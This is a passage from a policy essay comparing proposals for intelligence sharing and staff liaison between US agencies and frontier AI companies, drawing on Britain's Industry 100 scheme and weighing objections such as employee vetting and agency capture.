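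The centre would deal first with biological risks, then with chemical, nuclear and other threats, so it is aimed more at the misuse of AI models than at their theft. Suppose an intelligence agency knows that a foreign weapons programme is stuck on one step in growing a pathogen. If the agency told an AI company, the company could watch for questions about that step and adjust its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Without the intelligence, the company has to guess which of thousands of biology questions matter.

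In return, companies would report suspicious patterns of use, dangerous prompts and answers, what their models can do, and evidence that foreign actors are targeting them. They wouldn't hand over proprietary information or logs that identify users.

Hersman's model is the National Counterterrorism Center, which the United States set up in 2004 to combine what different agencies knew about terrorists. She values its legal rules on Americans' data and its ability to bring the NSA and CIA together. But the centre mainly serves officials, so it is less useful as a guide to warning companies. Its record is also mixed. In December 2009 a passenger tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit, even though agencies already had information that could have identified him as a threat. The Senate Intelligence Committee later found that the centre wasn't adequately organised for its job.

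Laws on proliferation and exports restrict the sharing of information that could help someone build a weapon, so a company that discovers its model can give such help may break the law by describing the discovery to the wrong person. Hersman points out that this makes silence the safer choice. She wants clear rules on who may receive such findings and legal protection for companies that report them, though she accepts that the protection may require Congress to act.

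### Reports from companies to the government

Egan, Michaels and Withers (2025) are more concerned with what officials don't know about AI. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, they want CAISI to lead the government's work on AI risks. They also recommend stronger protection for whistleblowers at AI companies and seats for the industry in the AI ISAC that the White House proposed in July 2025.

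They also want officials to plan for compulsory testing and information sharing, in case companies stop volunteering. They expect voluntary arrangements to weaken as companies have more to lose by being open. That is plausible, but a company compelled to give officials information may be less willing to discuss an embarrassing break-in informally.

In *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense*, Kertai and Castro call for channels that give agencies early insight into how attackers use AI, and for joint testing environments where agencies and companies could try models against realistic attacks. Their proposed $500 million in matching credits would pay for finding and fixing flaws in important software and wouldn't fund liaison.

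### What do the companies want?

In 2025 Anthropic asked for "systematic collaboration between frontier AI companies and intelligence community agencies", as quoted by Mitch and colleagues. The company wanted classified and unclassified channels, and faster security clearances for people in the industry.

OpenAI's blueprint for federal AI law, published in June 2026, notes that only the government has classified intelligence and deep expertise on weapons of mass destruction. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) replies that the clearances and sharing arrangements needed to use these to test models don't yet exist in usable form. She suspects that getting the intelligence to the right people could be much harder than gathering it.

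The six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have all signed its agreement on sharing threats and vulnerabilities. Chris Meserole, who runs the Forum, is wary of new institutions, and argued in *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, that strengthening existing channels would be faster than building new ones (Meserole, 2026). He asked for clear guidance on what antitrust and export laws let companies share, and on when the public could obtain what they tell the government. He also wanted channels to carry fewer, more useful messages.

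Hersman and Meserole disagree about whether the existing channels can be made good enough. The channels probably can be for hostile server addresses, which an agency can release without explaining how it found them. Hersman has the better case on biological weapons, where a company may need the secret details themselves. Her centre could be quite small if it handled only such cases and left the rest to existing channels.

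### Which proposals embed people?

| Proposal | Where staff would sit | Who would need clearance | Main flow of information | Main threats | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosen and Covino | In their own organisations, with outside experts joining the government in a crisis | The outside experts, and anyone receiving classified reports | Both ways | Theft, sabotage and attacks using AI | Unstated for liaison; $84 million a year for CAISI |
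| Hersman | Some in a joint centre, on rotation or secondment | A core group of US citizens | Both ways | Biological risks first, then other weapons | Government and companies |
| CSET | In their own organisations | Unstated | Both ways | Model theft and misuse | Existing budgets for many measures |
| Mitch and colleagues | In their own organisations | Selected company staff, unless a tearline is enough | Both ways | Theft by hackers and insiders | Government for security tests; both for vetting |
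| Egan and colleagues | In their own organisations | Unstated | Company to government | Dangerous abilities and AI incidents | Government for CAISI |
| Kertai and Castro | Partly in joint testing environments | Unstated | Company to government | Attacks using AI | Government and others, through matching credits |
| Meserole | In their own organisations | Unstated | Between companies, and from them to the government | Threats specific to advanced models | Industry supports the Forum |

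Only Hersman's proposal includes embedded liaison as routine practice. Company staff could spend time in the centre and then return to their employers. She doesn't say whether government staff would work at the companies. No other author calls for a permanent intelligence officer in a developer's office.

Rosen and Covino's National AI Reserve Corps would embed people only in an emergency. The government would clear experts in advance and could then call them up as temporary employees. They could bring useful knowledge into the government during a crisis, but experts who arrive after an attack can't provide early warning of it. The Corps could help indirectly if its members got to know agency staff during exercises.

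RAND proposes bringing the two sides together for red-teaming, which Memorandum 11 also offers. Some such government exercises last for months. At first, the testers would work openly with the company's defenders, so that both sides could see which attacks went unnoticed. The contact is close, but it ends with the test. CISA lost some of its testers in early 2025, so the service might be hard to get.

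### Britain's Industry 100

Britain already embeds company staff in the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ. The NCSC's Industry 100 programme began in October 2016, according to The Paypers, and brings in people from companies for between one day a week and one day a month. Their employers continue to pay them, which the NCSC says protects their independence. They all need Security Check clearance, one of Britain's standard levels of vetting.

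Staff from rival companies work alongside one another and government employees. A witness described this to Canada's parliament as "neutral territory", according to openparliament.ca. Before the agency recommends a defence to everyone, a telecoms engineer could tell an analyst that it would break half the country's routers.

The scheme was slow to fill its places. UKAuthority's *National Cyber Security Centre says it still has roles to fill* reported a new call for recruits after the launch. By October 2025 the NCSC had a record 160 participants, 43 of whom had joined that year. All 160 are part-time, and together they are equivalent to between 7 and 32 full-time staff.

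The NCSC reports that hosts rated more than 80 percent of participants as "valuable" or better. The hosts are the government teams that received the free help, so their ratings don't measure what the employers gained. The listed results include research on attacks against satellite navigation in aviation and help designing Share and Defend, the centre's system for sharing indicators. The work on Share and Defend is relevant to warnings, because people who receive indicators at work are likely to know what makes them usable. But the centre hasn't described a company that stopped an intrusion because one of its employees was on the scheme.

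Companies that can't spare anyone for a day a month can join a looser group called Cyber League. According to NCSC's *Cyber League*, the group is for organisations that provide security services or products to UK customers. ITPro's *Inside the NCSC's plan to create a national threat tracking A-Team* reports that participants must pass security checks and have lived in Britain for the previous five years. The article doesn't mention a citizenship requirement, so a foreign engineer who has lived there that long may be able to take part.

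An American copy of Industry 100 would cost the government little. An AI company that seconded an engineer earning $500,000 a year for one day a week would give up about $100,000 of that person's time annually. A large developer could easily afford this, but a start-up with one security engineer probably couldn't.

US conflict-of-interest law could be a bigger obstacle. It generally bars government employees, including temporary ones, from working on matters that affect their outside employer's finances, unless officials grant a waiver. Someone from OpenAI could probably help design a better format for warnings, but might need a waiver to advise on a threat to OpenAI itself, where they'd be most useful.

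### How do AI companies differ from contractors and carriers?

Khan puts the number of frontier AI companies at roughly five, while the NSA's Collaboration Center has 1,900 partners and more than 100,000 defence contractors to protect. Assigning three analysts to each of the Forum's six members would require 18 people, while doing the same for the Collaboration Center's partners would require 5,700. An agency could therefore give AI companies regular conversations that most contractors will never get.

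The large telecom carriers were also few in number and well connected to government, and Salt Typhoon still got into their networks. Closer contact with AI companies might help just as little unless agencies also collect intelligence on the people trying to steal from those companies.

AI companies are harder to brief on classified matters than carriers or big defence contractors because they depend heavily on researchers born abroad, and US clearances are normally for citizens. A cleared security chief might learn that hackers are targeting a training system and be unable to tell the foreign engineer who runs it. Hersman accepts that secrets can't circulate widely in such companies, so she would rely on a few cleared people, one-off briefings, tearlines and a timetable for lowering the classification of reports. Mitch and colleagues add that newer developers may also lack secure rooms for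 reading secret material, although Google already handles some.

Tearlines, the releasable parts of secret reports, matter more than clearances for AI companies. If the writer of a report includes the server address and the name of the system under attack in the tearline, an engineer of any nationality can act on it.

The NSA's services for contractors also do little about insiders. Blocking malicious websites wouldn't have found the recording device in OpenAI's conference room, and scanning Google's network from outside wouldn't have stopped an engineer from uploading files he was allowed to open. The FBI would naturally handle such cases, so an AI company would need a contact there even if the NSA were its main partner. Hersman's centre would stay apart from domestic law enforcement, so it would need a quick way to tell the FBI that a company employee may be a spy.

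AI companies also often have better data than the agencies. Defence contractors see attacks on their own networks, but an AI company may also see attackers planning operations against other organisations, as Anthropic did when hackers used Claude. A system that only sends warnings from the agency to the company would waste much of what the company knows.

A developer with only civilian customers also isn't bound by the contract clause that requires defence contractors to report cyber incidents. Voluntary liaison could fill part of this gap if every company reported its findings, as in RAND's phishing example. But a developer may not want its rivals to know about a theft, and in a group of only five or six companies, removing its name from the report would do little to hide its identity.

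### Objections and replies

Close relations with intelligence agencies could compromise a company's independence. A developer that relies on the NSA for warnings may find it hard to refuse if the agency asks for early access to a model or for information about foreign users. Hersman would keep the centre separate from foreign intelligence collection, bar officials from using shared data to punish companies, and let companies help govern the centre.

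These safeguards would help, but people who return to the NSA or CIA after a rotation can't forget what they learned. Rules can also loosen over time. In 2012 the government let the Counterterrorism Center, which is Hersman's model, keep some data on Americans with no known link to terrorism for up to five years instead of 180 days. A law would be harder to change than an agency's internal rules but would take longer to pass.

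Companies can also influence the agencies. Discussing OpenAI's proposals for CAISI, Khan warns that an agency that keeps revising its standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party it deals with. A role in governing a threat centre protects companies from the agencies, but also gives them more say over what the centre investigates. A company might prefer that the centre study foreign hackers rather than the company's own poor security.

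Another objection is that liaison could become a way to watch employees. Mitch and colleagues describe several forms of vetting. The government could extend full clearances to people in sensitive jobs, who would face continuous checks of criminal, financial and terrorism records. It could investigate someone's possible links to foreign intelligence without granting a clearance, which might work for foreign nationals but would require new legal powers. Or a company could submit names and get back a pass or fail.

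Many of the people flagged as spies would be innocent, because few employees are spies. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, five of whom are spies, and a check catches 80 percent of spies but wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag four spies and about 50 innocent people, so more than nine in ten of those flagged would be innocent. These numbers are invented, but even a much better check would have this problem. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1 percent, it would still flag about five innocent people along with the four spies.

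Mitch and colleagues acknowledge the risks of false positives, lost talent and invaded privacy. They recommend clear limits on the use of the data and transparent rules for deciding who can hold a job. But if the only result is a "fail", the employer can't weigh the evidence and the employee can't dispute it. It would be fairer to treat a "fail" as a reason to investigate, and to vet only the few people who can copy the weights or change the systems that protect them.

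Liaison could also favour established companies. If agencies use the Frontier Model Forum as their main contact, as CSET suggests they could, they would leave out Elon Musk's xAI, which isn't one of its six members. Hersman's proposed incentives could increase the advantage, since participants might get intelligence as well as protection from lawsuits and export penalties. She wants the centre to be open to new companies from the start. The centre would also pool anonymised data itself, so that rivals wouldn't risk breaking antitrust law by exchanging it directly.

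Newcomers can be admitted, but that gives no company a right to join. Under a fairer rule, every American company whose model passes a certain level of ability would be offered the same warnings, even without a defence contract or Forum membership. The NSA's new hacking benchmark could provide the threshold, but it is classified, so a start-up couldn't tell in advance whether it would qualify.
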